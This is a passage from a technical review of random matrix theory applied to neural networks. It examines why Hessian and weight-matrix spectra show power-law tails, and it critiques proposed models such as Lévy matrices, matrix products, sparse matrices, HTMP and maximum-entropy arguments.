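On log-log axes, the density of a power law λ^(−β) has a constant slope of −β, whereas the slope of the semicircle density falls from zero at the centre to minus infinity at the edge. For positive λ, the two slopes are equal only at λ = 2σ√(β/(1 + β)).

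| Slope | λ as a share of the edge 2σ | Density as a share of its peak |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| −2 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| −3 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| −10 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

On log-log axes, the slope of the semicircle density steepens from −2 to −3 while λ grows by only 6%. Most exponents fitted to Hessians fall in this range. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced points in that window would have an R² of about 0.997, higher than the 0.99 that Papyan reported for his power laws. But over the decade that ends where the slope is −3, the semicircle density falls by a factor of two, while a power law with β = 2 falls by a factor of 100.

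For the Marchenko–Pastur law with q = 1 and σ = 1, the slope of the density on log-log axes is −2/(4 − λ). It steepens from −2 at λ = 3 to −3 at λ = 3.33, a range 11% wide. The measured tails span factors of about 20 to 1,000, which is far too wide for either law to reproduce.

### Granziol's comparison with trained networks

Granziol compared the classical laws with the Hessians of VGG-16 and PreResNet-110, two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. Both spectra had a large peak at zero, an asymmetric bulk and outliers. The classical laws did not fit the bulk, even allowing for the outliers. He did not fit a power law to the full Hessian, so this comparison is evidence against the classical laws but not for any particular tail.

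Granziol then split VGG-16's Hessian into G and R. For a network with more parameters than data, the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts a spike at zero, then a gap, then a bulk. G had no gap at the end of training. Nearly all its nonzero eigenvalues clustered near zero, and their density fell rapidly with distance from zero. He notes that letting σ shrink to zero would close the gap but would also move the whole spectrum to zero.

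CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images and 100 classes. If every output on every image counted as an independent data point, q would be about 3. Two thirds of the eigenvalues would then be zero, and the rest would span a factor of 13 at most. Counting only the images gives q = 306 and a factor of 1.3. Granziol places the centre of the predicted bulk at σ², but that is the average over all the eigenvalues, including the zeros. The non-zero ones average qσ², which puts the prediction even further from what he measured. Smoothing could hide a small gap, so the way the density piles up near zero is stronger evidence than the missing gap.

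R did not fit its model, the semicircle, either. On a logarithmic vertical axis, a semicircle is nearly flat and then drops abruptly, but the measured density had a sharp peak near zero and decayed steeply on both sides. Granziol reported excellent agreement with a power law derived from products of random Gaussian matrices. Unlike Papyan, Granziol also found outliers in R, though smaller than those in G. The two used different networks and datasets, which may explain the difference.

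Too little data cannot fully explain the peak at zero. The Marchenko–Pastur law has zero eigenvalues only when q exceeds 1. Arjevani (2026) points out in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* that the large cluster near zero persists when there are more samples than parameters, and also in the Hessian of the expected loss, which averages over the whole data distribution instead of a sample. His main test case is a three-layer network trained to classify points from a mixture of normal distributions. Since very small networks show the same pattern, he argues that the explanation should not depend on a limit of infinite size.

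He proposes that a trained network lies close to a more symmetric configuration whose Hessian has many exactly equal eigenvalues. In one example with 15 classes, only 29 eigenvalues at that configuration stay away from zero. Moving back to the trained network breaks the symmetry, and an eigenvalue that occurred 14 times splits into 14 separate outliers. This explains clusters and outliers, but not a smooth tail.

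### Which results about critical points fail

The spin-glass theory of Choromanska and colleagues models the Hessian at a critical point as a shifted GOE matrix. The model has exponentially many critical points, so a statement about all of them holds only if exceptions are exponentially rare. They are rare enough for the GOE, because the probability that the k-th smallest eigenvalue lies more than ε above the lower edge is at most e^(−CP²), where C depends on ε.

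Granziol points out that the proof of this bound requires Gaussian entries with equal variances. Other Wigner matrices have the same semicircle, but for them he has only the P^(−1/4) rate, which is much too slow. So even if the density is a perfect semicircle, the theory no longer guarantees that critical points with high loss are saddles with many negative eigenvalues.

He adds that outliers invalidate the claim entirely, which seems too strong if their number is fixed. By the counting argument above, adding a matrix of rank r removes at most r negative eigenvalues, and the number of negative eigenvalues at a typical high-loss saddle in the model is proportional to P. When r is small, a saddle with a million negative eigenvalues would still have almost all of them.

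The prediction that critical points form layers is more fragile, because a single negative outlier turns a minimum into a saddle. The networks Granziol studied had negative outliers separated from the bulk. Baskerville's version of the theory for general activation functions includes a low-rank addition to the GOE and still has bands of low critical points, so some form of the result may still hold with a few outliers, but a power-law tail contains far more.

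Pennington and Bahri's 3/2 power also depends on the spectrum having a square-root edge. If the density rose as the a-th power of the distance from the edge, the number of negative eigenvalues would grow with exponent a + 1. The measured spectra have no square-root edge, so there is no reason to expect an exponent of 3/2 in real networks. Granziol expects similar problems for other proofs that use the exact form of the classical laws.

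The conclusions may still be true. Choromanska and colleagues found by training networks that larger networks reach more similar losses, and this finding does not depend on the GOE. They also noted in their introduction that the minima of large networks tend to have many Hessian eigenvalues near zero, whereas the GOE's semicircle has no peak there.

### The spacings still match

The classical theory predicts the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues as well as their density, and its predictions about the gaps hold up. Baskerville, Granziol and Keating (2021), in *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning*, trained networks small enough that their Hessians could be diagonalised exactly. The Hessians for handwritten digits had between 7,850 and 20,060 rows. The eigenvalue densities had outliers and a large peak near zero, and looked nothing like a semicircle.

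To compare gaps, they first removed the effect of the density, a step known as unfolding. They computed many Hessians, each on a batch of 64 images, and used two thirds to estimate the average cumulative curve. This curve converts each eigenvalue of the remaining Hessians into its expected rank, which makes the average gap 1 everywhere. The gaps between these ranks followed Wigner's formula for repelling eigenvalues.

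They also measured the ratio of each gap to the one before it, which needs no unfolding. For the GOE, this ratio r has a density close to

27(r + r²) / (8(1 + r + r²)^(5/2))

The ratios matched too. The agreement held for training and test data, for trained and untrained networks, and for a small convolutional network. It also held for the Hessian and G of a network that predicted bicycle hire from 13 inputs.

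A matrix can have classical eigenvalue spacings and any density. Take a GOE matrix, keep its eigenvectors, and replace each eigenvalue λ with F(λ), where F is a smooth increasing function that turns the semicircle into a power law. Over a few neighbouring eigenvalues F is almost a straight line, so it stretches adjacent gaps by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. The curvature of F matters only at the extreme end of the tail, where the gaps are wide. Baskerville and colleagues showed the same thing with simulated Hessians of random functions. They changed the density by varying two constants, adding 20 outliers or adding 100 flat directions, and the histograms of the gap ratios stayed indistinguishable.

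The match is limited evidence about tails. Before unfolding, Baskerville and colleagues discarded eigenvalues smaller than 10⁻²⁰ in magnitude, which a computer cannot distinguish from zero. In the largest network, this removed 29% to 40% of the eigenvalues and left 12,000 to 14,000 in each spectrum. Most of these were probably in the bulk, so the test provides little evidence about repulsion in the tail. The networks were also at least 500 times smaller than VGG-16, and nobody can yet diagonalise a Hessian as large as VGG-16's. Still, the result suggests that the eigenvalues of a Hessian repel one another, as those of weight matrices do. If so, goodness-of-fit tests that assume independent draws are equally poorly justified for both.

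### The assumptions that fail

*EigenTrack* (2025), a method for detecting false statements by language models, uses both classical laws as baselines for pure noise. If a matrix's spectrum departs from them, the matrix is not noise of that kind, but the departure alone does not reveal what structure it has. Each assumption used to derive the laws rules out a way to get a tail, so the assumptions suggest where to look for that structure.

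The entries of a Hessian cannot be independent, because there are far more of them than there are numbers from which they are computed. VGG-16's Hessian has about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ distinct entries, all determined by the training images, their labels and the network's weights, which amount to about 1.7 × 10⁸ numbers. Dependence alone does not rule out the classical laws, as Wigner's success in describing the spacings between nuclear energy levels showed. But Baskerville and colleagues note that the semicircle law, unlike the spacing law, relies on independence.

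In the derivation of the semicircle, independence makes the cross terms in vᵀ(M′ − zI)⁻¹v average to zero. In a network, the derivative of an output with respect to the weight from unit j to unit i is the activity of unit j times the sensitivity of the output to unit i. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, one example's gradient for a given output therefore has 262,144 entries built from only 1,024 numbers. Entries that share a factor vary together, so their cross terms need not average to zero.

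Equal variances make every diagonal entry of the resolvent satisfy the same equation. Granziol sampled rows of VGG-16's Hessian and found that the distribution of entries differed in shape from row to row. On average, 84% of a row's entries were below 10⁻⁶, but this share varied by 13 percentage points.

If a large matrix consists of many independent Wigner blocks along its diagonal, each with its own σ, its spectrum is a mixture of semicircles. If the values of σ have a density proportional to σ^(−β), the mixture has a tail proportional to λ^(−β), even though each block's spectrum has a sharp edge. Unequal variances can therefore create a tail even when the entries are independent. But the variances must cover a wide range, because the spectrum of a matrix with independent entries is bounded if the sum of the variances in each row is bounded.

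The third assumption is that the data are uncorrelated and that every example counts equally. Liao and Mahoney dropped both conditions for models that depend on the inputs x only through a weighted sum h = wᵀx. The Hessian of such a model is

H = (1/N) Σ_i g_i x_i x_iᵀ

where g_i is the second derivative of the loss with respect to h on example i. For normally distributed inputs, they derived the limiting spectrum exactly as the number of parameters and the number of examples grow together. It depends on the distribution of g and on the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the inputs. The Marchenko–Pastur law returns when g is constant and the covariance matrix is the identity. In general, the spectrum of H is bounded if and only if both the values of g and the eigenvalues of the covariance are bounded.

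A test of this used 800 parameters and 6,000 examples. With logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, g never exceeds 1/4, and the spectrum looked like a rescaled Marchenko–Pastur law, although it was formally a different law. With exponential loss, g followed a log-normal distribution and the spectrum had a long upper tail.

The average g in this experiment is about 1.6, but the largest of 6,000 values is typically about 36. The example with the largest value adds a matrix whose only non-zero eigenvalue is about 4.8, while a Marchenko–Pastur law with the average g would end at 3.1. The resulting tail is closer to a log-normal than to a power law.

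Logistic loss is more relevant for classifiers. Its curvature cannot create an unbounded spectrum, but it can create a wide one. If a trained classifier assigns probability 0.9999 to an example's correct label, the curvature g for that example is about 0.0001. At probability 0.5, g is 0.25, about 2,500 times as large.

The covariance of the inputs also mattered. When half of the input directions had variance 1 and the other half variance 4, the spectrum split into two bulks. Liao and Mahoney concluded that the resemblance to the Marchenko–Pastur law is not robust, since changing the model, the loss or the covariance destroys it.

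If the eigenvalues of the covariance follow a power law, so does the spectrum of H, as the spike formula given earlier shows. With q = 0.25 and a variance of 1 in all other directions, a direction with variance 10 produces an eigenvalue of 10.28, and one with variance 100 produces an eigenvalue of 100.25. The shift stays near q as the variance grows, so the upper tail of the covariance passes into the spectrum almost unchanged. The classical law has no tail because it assumes the same variance in every direction. *Depth, Not Data* says the prevailing view is that the Hessian inherits its few dominant eigenvalues from the data in this way, and argues that the depth of the network can create them instead.

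## Random matrix models that do have power-law tails

Some random matrix models that drop one of the classical assumptions have power-law tails. Such a model explains a measured tail only if it gives the right exponent and the network's matrix has the property that produces the tail.

### Heavy-tailed entries

A Lévy matrix is symmetric with independent entries, like a Wigner matrix, but its entries have infinite variance. The probability that an entry exceeds t in absolute value falls as t^(−μ), with μ between 0 and 2. Ben Arous and Guionnet (2007), in *The Spectrum of Heavy Tailed Random Matrices*, proved that the spectrum approaches a fixed shape if the entries are divided by about n^(1/μ) instead of √n. This shape has no edge, and its density at large |λ| is proportional to |λ|^(−β), where β = 1 + μ lies between 1 and 3.

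Counting the large entries gives the same exponent. Suppose the entry x in row i and column j is far larger than anything else in rows i and j. On coordinates i and j, the matrix is almost a 2 × 2 matrix with zeros on the diagonal and x off it, which has eigenvalues x and −x. Each huge entry therefore adds one eigenvalue at each end of the spectrum. The matrix has about n²/2 distinct entries, and after division by n^(1/μ), a fraction λ^(−μ)/n of them exceeds λ. About nλ^(−μ)/2 eigenvalues are then larger than λ, so the fraction above λ falls as λ^(−μ) and the density as λ^(−1−μ).

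The proof starts from the Schur complement formula, as the derivation of the semicircle did. In that derivation, the term vᵀ(M′ − zI)⁻¹v converged to a fixed value because it summed many small squares. With infinite variance, a few large entries of v dominate the sum, which stays random however large the matrix is. The quadratic equation for m then becomes an equation for a probability distribution. Ben Arous and Guionnet note that removing all entries above a level well below each row's typical largest entry restores the semicircle, so the tail depends entirely on rare, large entries.

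Belinschi, Dembo and Guionnet (2008) derived the limiting eigenvalue density of XXᵀ when the entries of X are heavy-tailed, in *Spectral measure of heavy tailed band and covariance random matrices*. According to *Around the circular law* (2011), the singular values of X have the same tail exponent as the entries. The eigenvalues of XXᵀ are the squares of these singular values, so β = 1 + μ/2. For μ between 2 and 4, the same formula describes a few eigenvalues beyond a classical bulk.

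| Matrix | Measured β | Required μ |
|---|---|---|
| R, VGG11 | 2.2 to 2.7 | 1.2 to 1.7 |
| Hessian, LeNet on four datasets | 1.91 to 1.99 | 0.91 to 0.99 |
| Hessian, language model | 2.54 | 1.54 |
| G, language model | 2.04 | 2.08 |
| Weights, AlexNet's first fully connected layer | 2.29 | 2.58 |

The weights fail this test. AlexNet's layer has 38 million weights, and if they were heavy-tailed with μ = 2.58, the largest would be several hundred times the typical size, compared with about 5.6 standard deviations from zero if they were normally distributed. The failure agrees with the report by Hodgkinson and colleagues that individual weights are not heavy-tailed.

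There is less evidence about Hessian entries. Granziol found that 84% of the sampled entries in VGG-16's Hessian were below 10⁻⁶. The exponent μ depends on the largest entries, but this result still allows a rough check. If the other entries followed a power law with μ = 1 starting at 10⁻⁶, the largest of the 1.2 × 10¹⁴ distinct entries would be about 2 × 10⁷. No entry of a symmetric matrix can exceed the largest eigenvalue in magnitude, and training with Granziol's smallest step size, 0.0005, becomes unstable at eigenvalues of a few thousand. A μ near 1 is therefore implausible for this network unless the power law starts at much larger values. With μ = 1.54, the largest entry would be about 400, which this check does not rule out.

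In a Lévy matrix model, each tail eigenvector should also be concentrated on two parameters, and the largest eigenvalues should be distributed like independent random points, without repulsion. Ben Arous and Guionnet attribute the eigenvalue result to Soshnikov. In the language model of Meterez and colleagues, the tail eigenvectors were spread over all types of layer in proportion to each type's size. Randomly placed pairs of parameters would give the same proportions on average, so counting the parameters involved in each eigenvector would be a sharper test.

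### Correlated data

Real data vary much more in some directions than in others. Keep the matrix (1/N)XXᵀ from the Marchenko–Pastur law, but let the columns of X have a covariance matrix with eigenvalues t₁ to t_P instead of a single variance σ². With constant curvature, the equations of Liao and Mahoney reduce to

m(z) = (1/P) Σ_i 1/(t_i/(1 + δ) − z)

δ = (1/N) Σ_i t_i/(t_i/(1 + δ) − z)

The second equation is self-consistent (δ appears on both sides), so it has to be solved for δ at every z. If every t_i equals σ², then δ = qσ²m, and the first equation becomes the quadratic for the Marchenko–Pastur law.

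The equations show what happens to a tail. The sum for m resembles that of a matrix with eigenvalues t_i/(1 + δ), so a large variance t produces an eigenvalue near the z for which t = z(1 + δ). Far out in the tail, most t_i are much smaller than z, and δ is close to −(Σt_i)/(Nz). Substituting this gives

z ≈ t + (Σ_i t_i)/N

The spike formula's shift of about q extends to a whole tail, where every large eigenvalue moves up by the total variance divided by the number of examples.

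Suppose the variances fall as t_k = t₁/k for ten million parameters, and the sample has one million examples. The total variance is about 16.7t₁, so the shift is at most 0.0000167t₁. That is less than 10% of t_k for roughly the first 6,000 eigenvalues. Further down the spectrum, a small sample distorts the tail, so the measured slope can differ from the covariance's slope.

A theorem about products gives the same result in the limit. By Breiman's lemma, if X has a power-law tail and Y is an independent positive number with a much lighter tail, XY has the same exponent as X, because XY is very large almost only when X is. Hodgkinson and colleagues use a matrix version from a 2022 paper by Kołodziejek and Szpojankowski, in which the covariance matrix replaces X and a classical Marchenko–Pastur matrix M replaces Y. If the fraction of covariance eigenvalues above z falls as z^(−(β−1)), and the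 average of λ^β over the eigenvalues of M is finite, the fraction for the combined matrix falls in the same way, up to a constant factor. A Marchenko–Pastur spectrum is bounded, so this average is always finite.

The factor arises because a covariance eigenvector u with a large variance t contributes an eigenvalue of about t·uᵀMu. Since u points in a random direction relative to the eigenvectors of M, uᵀMu is close to the average eigenvalue of M, which is 1 when σ = 1.

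The curvature g of the loss on each example can also have a tail, as it did with the exponential loss. Liao and Mahoney also consider phase retrieval, which recovers a vector w from squared measurements (wᵀx)². At the correct w, g is proportional to the square of a normal variable, so it has no upper limit, but its density falls exponentially, which gives a long tail but not a power law.

This model can reproduce any β, and its eigenvalues repel one another at close range, as Hessian eigenvalues do. Its weakness is that it takes the exponent as an input instead of predicting it. For G, the relevant covariance is that of the network's gradients, not the raw images or text, so a power law in the data can explain the one in G only if the gradients preserve it. With constant curvature, the model also has no negative eigenvalues, so it cannot describe R. Hodgkinson and colleagues argue that the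 data alone cannot set the exponent, because different architectures trained on the same data have different exponents.

### Products of random matrices

A network applies one weight matrix after another, which suggests modelling its Hessian with products of random matrices. Granziol fitted R for VGG-16 with the formula

p(λ) = |λ|^(−2+2/L) / (Lπσ²) for |λ| ≤ σ, and zero beyond,

where L is the number of matrices multiplied. He cites Burda, Janik and Waclaw (2009), in *Spectrum of the Product of Independent Random Gaussian Matrices*, for the formula, but theirs has σ^(2/L) in the denominator instead of σ². Only their version has a total probability of 1 for every σ.

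A more serious problem is that their formula gives a density per unit area of the complex plane. A product of symmetric matrices is generally not symmetric, and its eigenvalues fill a disc of radius σ. R is symmetric, so its eigenvalues all lie on the real line, where the formula cannot be a probability density for L ≥ 2 because its integral diverges at zero. The integral converges in the plane because the area of a thin ring around zero shrinks with its radius.

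Bordenave, Caputo and Chafaï (2010) showed in *Spectrum of non-Hermitian heavy tailed random matrices* that the complex eigenvalues of a non-symmetric matrix with independent heavy-tailed entries do not have a heavy tail, unlike the eigenvalues of a symmetric Lévy matrix.

Granziol's good fit shows that R's density falls roughly as a power of λ over the range he plotted. But the exponent in his formula, 2 − 2/L, is always below 2, while Papyan measured 2.2 and 2.7 for R in a different network. The fit describes the shape of the spectrum but doesn't show that a product of random matrices produced it.

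For G, Granziol simulated matrices of the form PPᵀ, where P is a product of random matrices. *Eigenvalues and Singular Values of Products of Rectangular Gaussian Random Matrices* (Burda, Jarosz and colleagues, 2010) calculates their spectrum. For L square factors, the density near zero grows as λ^(−L/(L+1)). Granziol instead gives λ^(−(1+1/L)), which has the reciprocal exponent. For five factors the correct exponent is 0.83, not 1.2. An exponent of 1.2 is impossible because the density would again have an infinite integral at zero.

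The spectrum also has an edge. For square factors, Burda, Jarosz and colleagues give the equation

(M + 1)^(L+1) / M = z/σ²

where M(z) = Σ_k m_k/z^k and m_k is the average of λ^k. The edge is the smallest value of z for which the equation has a positive solution. The left side is smallest at M = 1/L, so the largest eigenvalue is σ²(L+1)^(L+1)/L^L. The average eigenvalue is σ².

| Factors L | Exponent near zero | Largest eigenvalue divided by the average |
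|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 6.75 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 14.9 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 273 |

The first row is the Marchenko–Pastur law with q = 1. Adding factors sharpens the peak at zero and moves the edge outwards, but the edge is still finite even with a hundred factors.

A density λ^(−β) has a finite integral near zero only if β is below 1, and far from zero only if β is above 1, so the exponent of a peak at zero cannot also be the exponent of an unlimited tail. In the model with five factors, the slope on logarithmic axes steepens from −0.83 near zero towards minus infinity at the edge of the spectrum. It lies between −2 and −3 only from about 9.8 to 11.9 times the average eigenvalue, an increase of about 20%.

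The product model does help explain the peak. If the matrices differ in width, the narrowest one limits the rank of the product, so many eigenvalues are exactly zero. Granziol connects these zeros to the observation that simple curves of low loss often join separately trained networks, which requires many nearly flat directions.

### Sparse matrices

Granziol also tried Wigner matrices in which most entries are zero. If each row has about k non-zero entries at random positions, all of size about 1, the semicircle ends at 2√k. Granziol quotes a result of Rodgers and Bray that the density beyond this edge is approximately

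p(λ) ≈ (ek/λ²)^(λ²)

This tail comes from rows with unusually many non-zero entries. A row with d of them produces an eigenvalue near √d, and a large d is extremely unlikely when the non-zero entries are placed at random. The slope of the density on logarithmic axes is −2λ² ln(λ²/k). At the semicircle's edge this is already about −11k, or −111 with ten non-zero entries per row. All exponents measured in neural networks are far smaller in magnitude.

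Real Hessians are also far outside the sparse regime. Many eigenvalues fall outside the semicircle only if k, the average number of nonzero entries per row, is well below ln P, which is about 16.5 for VGG-16. In Granziol's sample, about 16% of each row's 15.3 million entries exceeded 10⁻⁶, or 2.4 million entries per row. He concludes that sparsity is relevant but cannot determine the spectrum alone. A sparse matrix would have a power-law tail if the number of nonzero entries per row followed a power law, but the tail would come from the unequal rows.

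### HTMP: noisy training and weak repulsion

The high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur distribution (HTMP) drops the assumption that a matrix's eigenvectors can point in any direction. Hodgkinson and colleagues start from a model of noisy training. In their model, training produces a probability distribution over weights, q, which minimises

average loss under q + T·KL(q‖π)

Here π is the distribution of the initial weights, T is a temperature that represents noise, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q has moved from π. The solution is q(θ) ∝ π(θ)e^(−L(θ)/T), so a lower temperature concentrates the distribution on weights with a low loss.

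They then split the network into its features Φ and the final layer's weights, and give each its own temperature. For squared loss, they can average over the final weights exactly. Let r be the temperature of the final weights divided by that of the features. As both temperatures approach zero, the kernel matrix M = ΦΦᵀ has the density

q(M) ∝ det(M)^(−a) · exp(−b tr(ΣM⁻¹)) · π(M)

with Σ = YYᵀ for the label matrix Y, a = rC/2 for C outputs, and a positive constant b. The exponential penalises features that make the true labels hard to produce. The determinant penalises features so varied that they could produce almost any labels. The neural tangent kernel has a density of the same form with a = r/2, and so does the Hessian if the training loss is zero.

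If Σ is the identity, the first two factors become a product of λ^(−a)e^(−b/λ) over the eigenvalues λ. If the eigenvalues were independent, each would follow an inverse-gamma law, which has a power-law tail with exponent a. The actual tail also depends on how strongly the eigenvalues repel one another.

Eigenvalues repel each other because the eigenvectors are free to vary. A symmetric 2 × 2 matrix has two equal eigenvalues only if its off-diagonal entry is zero and its diagonal entries are equal. Both conditions must hold, so nearly equal eigenvalues are rare. For a general symmetric matrix, the joint density of the eigenvalues contains a factor |λ_i − λ_j| for every pair. The density for a diagonal matrix has no such factors because its eigenvectors are fixed. For matrices in between, Hodgkinson and colleagues approximate the repulsion with a factor |λ_i − λ_j|^(κ/n) for every pair, where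 n is the number of rows. Setting κ = n gives ordinary repulsion, and κ = 0 gives none.

They calculated or estimated κ for several kinds of structure. The table shows the results of their formulas for a neural tangent kernel on 1,000 images and 10 classes, which has 10,000 rows.

| Structure of the matrix | κ |
|---|---|
| Diagonal | 0 |
| One 10 × 10 block per image, all blocks with the same eigenvectors | 0.01 |
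| One 10 × 10 block per image, unrelated eigenvectors | 9 |
| Eigenvectors that combine an image pattern with a class pattern (Kronecker-like) | 100 |
| No structure | 10,000 |

The tail exponent follows from moving one eigenvalue far from all the others. Its own factor falls as λ^(−a), while its n − 1 repulsion factors together grow as λ^κ. The density is therefore proportional to λ^(−(a−κ)), so

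β = a − κ

Near zero, the repulsion factors are almost constant, so the density is λ^(−a)e^(−b/λ). The exponents at the two ends of the spectrum therefore differ by exactly κ, and researchers could test this by fitting both ends of a measured kernel spectrum.

Hodgkinson and colleagues write the same result as β = 1 + (κ/2)(1/γ − 1), with γ = (κ/2)/(a − κ/2 − 1), and conclude that a smaller κ gives a heavier tail, which is true if γ stays fixed. But γ depends on κ. If a stays fixed instead, a smaller κ gives a lighter tail. With a = 5, for example, lowering κ from 3 to 1 raises β from 2 to 4. Wilson and colleagues find a similar reversal for weight matrices, where a larger κ gives a heavier tail at a fixed scale. More structure in a network's matrices therefore does not by itself imply a heavier tail.

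The theory gives different tails for kernel and weight matrices. Kernels have a true power law at the top. For weights, the exact-fit assumption described earlier makes the eigenvalues of WᵀW reciprocals of kernel-type eigenvalues, which gives a density at large λ of

p(λ) ∝ λ^(a−2) e^(−bλ)

This is a truncated power law with β = 2 − a. The model requires a > κ + 1, so β is below 1, whereas Martin and Mahoney's fits to weight matrices mostly gave values between 2 and 4. The slope of the HTMP density passes through −2 and −3, but λ less than doubles between those two points. HTMP can therefore match the overall shape of a weight spectrum, as fits to small classifiers show, but it does not produce the long straight tail reported for AlexNet.

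The spacings between eigenvalues are a bigger problem. With κ = 100 and 10,000 rows, the repulsion exponent is 0.01, so neighbouring eigenvalues should be spaced almost like independent points. But Thamm and colleagues found nearly full repulsion in weight matrices, and Baskerville and colleagues found it in small Hessians. The argument for the tail depends on weak repulsion, which these measurements do not show. The tail could still be right even if the spacings are wrong, because Hodgkinson and colleagues present their formula as an approximation to structured matrices.

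In their kernel experiments, Hodgkinson and colleagues found that the neural tangent kernels of all three networks already followed an inverse-gamma law across the whole spectrum before training, with a tail exponent below 2. After training, the spectrum had two humps, but they describe its right tail as not very different from before. The upper tail therefore seems to come largely from the architecture and the data rather than from training. In the formula, this effect would belong to the initial density π(M), which the derivation replaces with a simple repulsion factor.

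HTMP cannot predict an exponent in advance. A single measured β does not determine both κ and γ, and nobody sets the temperature ratio r directly. The Kronecker-like structure proposed for network kernels gives κ = 100 in the example above. At γ = 0.5 the exponent would then be 51, so steep that there would hardly be a tail, and reaching β = 2 would require γ = 0.98. Wilson and colleagues add a scale and a shift to the distribution and fit the parameters to the weights at each stage of training. They leave calculating the parameters from a network's design to future work.

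### The models compared

| Model | Assumption dropped | Tail | Fit to the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lévy, symmetric | Finite variance of the entries | β = 1 + μ | Covers the measured β of R and the Hessian, but nobody has shown that the entries have the required μ |
| XXᵀ with heavy-tailed entries | Finite variance, or a finite fourth moment | β = 1 + μ/2 | Fails for weights, whose entries are not heavy-tailed |
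| Marchenko–Pastur with a power-law covariance | Equal variance in every direction | Same β as the covariance | Can match G and its spacings, but takes β as an input |
| Products of random matrices | Independent entries | None: a peak at zero and a finite edge | Explains near-zero eigenvalues only |
| Sparse matrices | Mostly non-zero entries | Falls faster than any power | Too steep, and real Hessians are not sparse enough |
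| HTMP, kernels | Freely oriented eigenvectors | β = 1 + (κ/2)(1/γ − 1) | Right shape at both ends, but the predicted spacings are probably wrong |
| HTMP, weights | Freely oriented eigenvectors | Truncated power law with β below 1 | Matches the overall shape, but not a long tail with β between 2 and 4 |

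## What in the data or the training could cause the tail

The random matrix models that best match a measured tail take its exponent, or the structure that produces it, as an input. That input has to come from the data, the labels, the architecture or the training. How training produces even the simpler pattern of a few large eigenvalues in weight matrices is an open problem, according to *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026).

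### The maximum-entropy argument

Xie and colleagues derive the power law from the principle of maximum entropy. Of all the distributions that match a few known averages, the principle selects the one with the largest entropy, which adds the least information beyond those averages. Tang and colleagues extend this interpretation to language models.

For the Hessian, the known average comes from the volume of a minimum. Because the loss rises by ½λ_i t² at a distance t along eigenvector i, the region where it rises by less than ε is an ellipsoid with semi-axes √(2ε/λ_i), and its volume V satisfies

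ln V = constant − ½ Σ_i ln λ_i

Fixing V fixes the average of ln λ. Now maximise the entropy −∫ p ln p dλ over λ ≥ λ_min, with a multiplier β for the average of ln λ and a multiplier a for the total probability. Setting the derivative with respect to p(λ) to zero gives

−ln p(λ) − 1 − a − β ln λ = 0, so p(λ) ∝ λ^(−β)

The power law follows from the logarithm in the constraint. *Zipf's law, power laws, and maximum entropy* (Visser, 2012) gives the same derivation for whole numbers. The same steps with other constraints lead to other distributions.

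| Averages held fixed | Maximum-entropy density |
|---|---|
| λ | exponential |
| ln λ | power law |
| ln λ and λ | truncated power law |
| ln λ and (ln λ)² | log-normal |

These include the distributions that are hardest to tell apart from a power law in a measured spectrum. The argument therefore needs an independent reason why training would fix the average of ln λ and nothing else. Visser warns that the general form of the method can fit almost anything, and so can "predict almost nothing".

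The argument also leaves the exponent β free, so it does not predict β ≈ 2. The average of ln(λ/λ_min) determines β, as in a maximum-likelihood fit. An average of 1 gives β = 2, and an average of 0.65 gives β = 2.54. Inserting the measured average therefore only returns the fitted exponent.

Xie and colleagues leave out the minus sign in the volume term, and the signs change again later in their derivation, which still ends in a decreasing power law. If training fixes the volume, the omission is harmless because the constraint determines the multiplier's sign. The omission matters if training instead favours large volumes. Maximising the entropy plus w times ln V, both per eigenvalue, then gives p ∝ λ^(−w/2), but without the minus sign it would give λ^(+w/2), which rises with λ.

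Another problem is that the volume depends on every eigenvalue, so fixing it does not fix the average over the 1,000 largest, the ones Xie and colleagues fitted for LeNet. The volume is also infinite if any eigenvalue is zero, and the ellipsoid does not exist if any is negative.

Because the argument leaves the multiplier w free, no single measured exponent can refute it. A version in which w is the same for all networks would be testable, and the published fits already count against it. LeNet's β of 1.91 to 1.99 implies a w of 3.8 to 4.0, while the language model's 2.54 implies 5.1, although the two fits cover different parts of the spectrum. The predicted shape is also testable. The derivation doesn't depend on the architecture, so it should apply to any well-trained network, but the one-layer and linear networks that Xie and colleagues trained failed their goodness-of-fit test.

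### A tail inherited from the data

The correlated-data model needs a covariance with a power-law tail, and real data often have one. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) notes that researchers have known since the 1980s and 1990s that the covariance of natural images has a power-law spectrum. Hodgkinson and colleagues list CIFAR-10 and large language datasets as further examples, and add that theories built on such covariances have made successful predictions for simple models.

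A layer could pass this tail on to the Gauss–Newton term. For one layer, Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, writes the layer's part of G as a weighted average of

(h hᵀ) ⊗ (δ δᵀ)

where h is the layer's input and δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The Kronecker product ⊗ of two matrices has as its eigenvalues all the products of an eigenvalue of one with an eigenvalue of the other. If h and δ vary independently, the eigenvalues of the layer's part of G are a_i b_j, where the a_i belong to the covariance of the inputs and the b_j to that of the δ vectors.

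Suppose that the inputs contribute a factor a_i = 1/i and the δ vectors contribute a factor b_j = 1/j². For each j, the number of products a_i b_j above λ is about 1/(λj²). Summing over j gives about 1.64/λ, so the products have a rank exponent of 1, the same as the input factor. In general, the factor that decays more slowly sets the exponent. The data therefore determine the tail only if their factor decays more slowly than that of the δ vectors, which depend on the rest of the network and on the loss.

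Hodgkinson and colleagues object that different architectures trained on the same data have different exponents. This objection is strong for weight matrices but weaker for the Hessian, because the difference between LeNet and ResNet18 is about the size of the error in the ResNet18 fit. The optimiser's effect is better evidence, because changing the optimiser alone moved LeNet's β by up to 0.16.

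In a classifier with a single layer of weights, the outputs are linear in the parameters, so R is zero and h is the image itself. Inheritance from the images should be clearest in this network, but its spectrum failed the goodness-of-fit test for a power law. Xie and colleagues also trained on random labels, and found that the spectra for handwritten digits and for Gaussian noise looked alike. If the noise was uncorrelated, its covariance had no tail for the spectrum to inherit. They also used Avila, a dataset with only ten features per example. Its covariance has only ten eigenvalues, so it cannot be the source of a tail hundreds of eigenvalues long.

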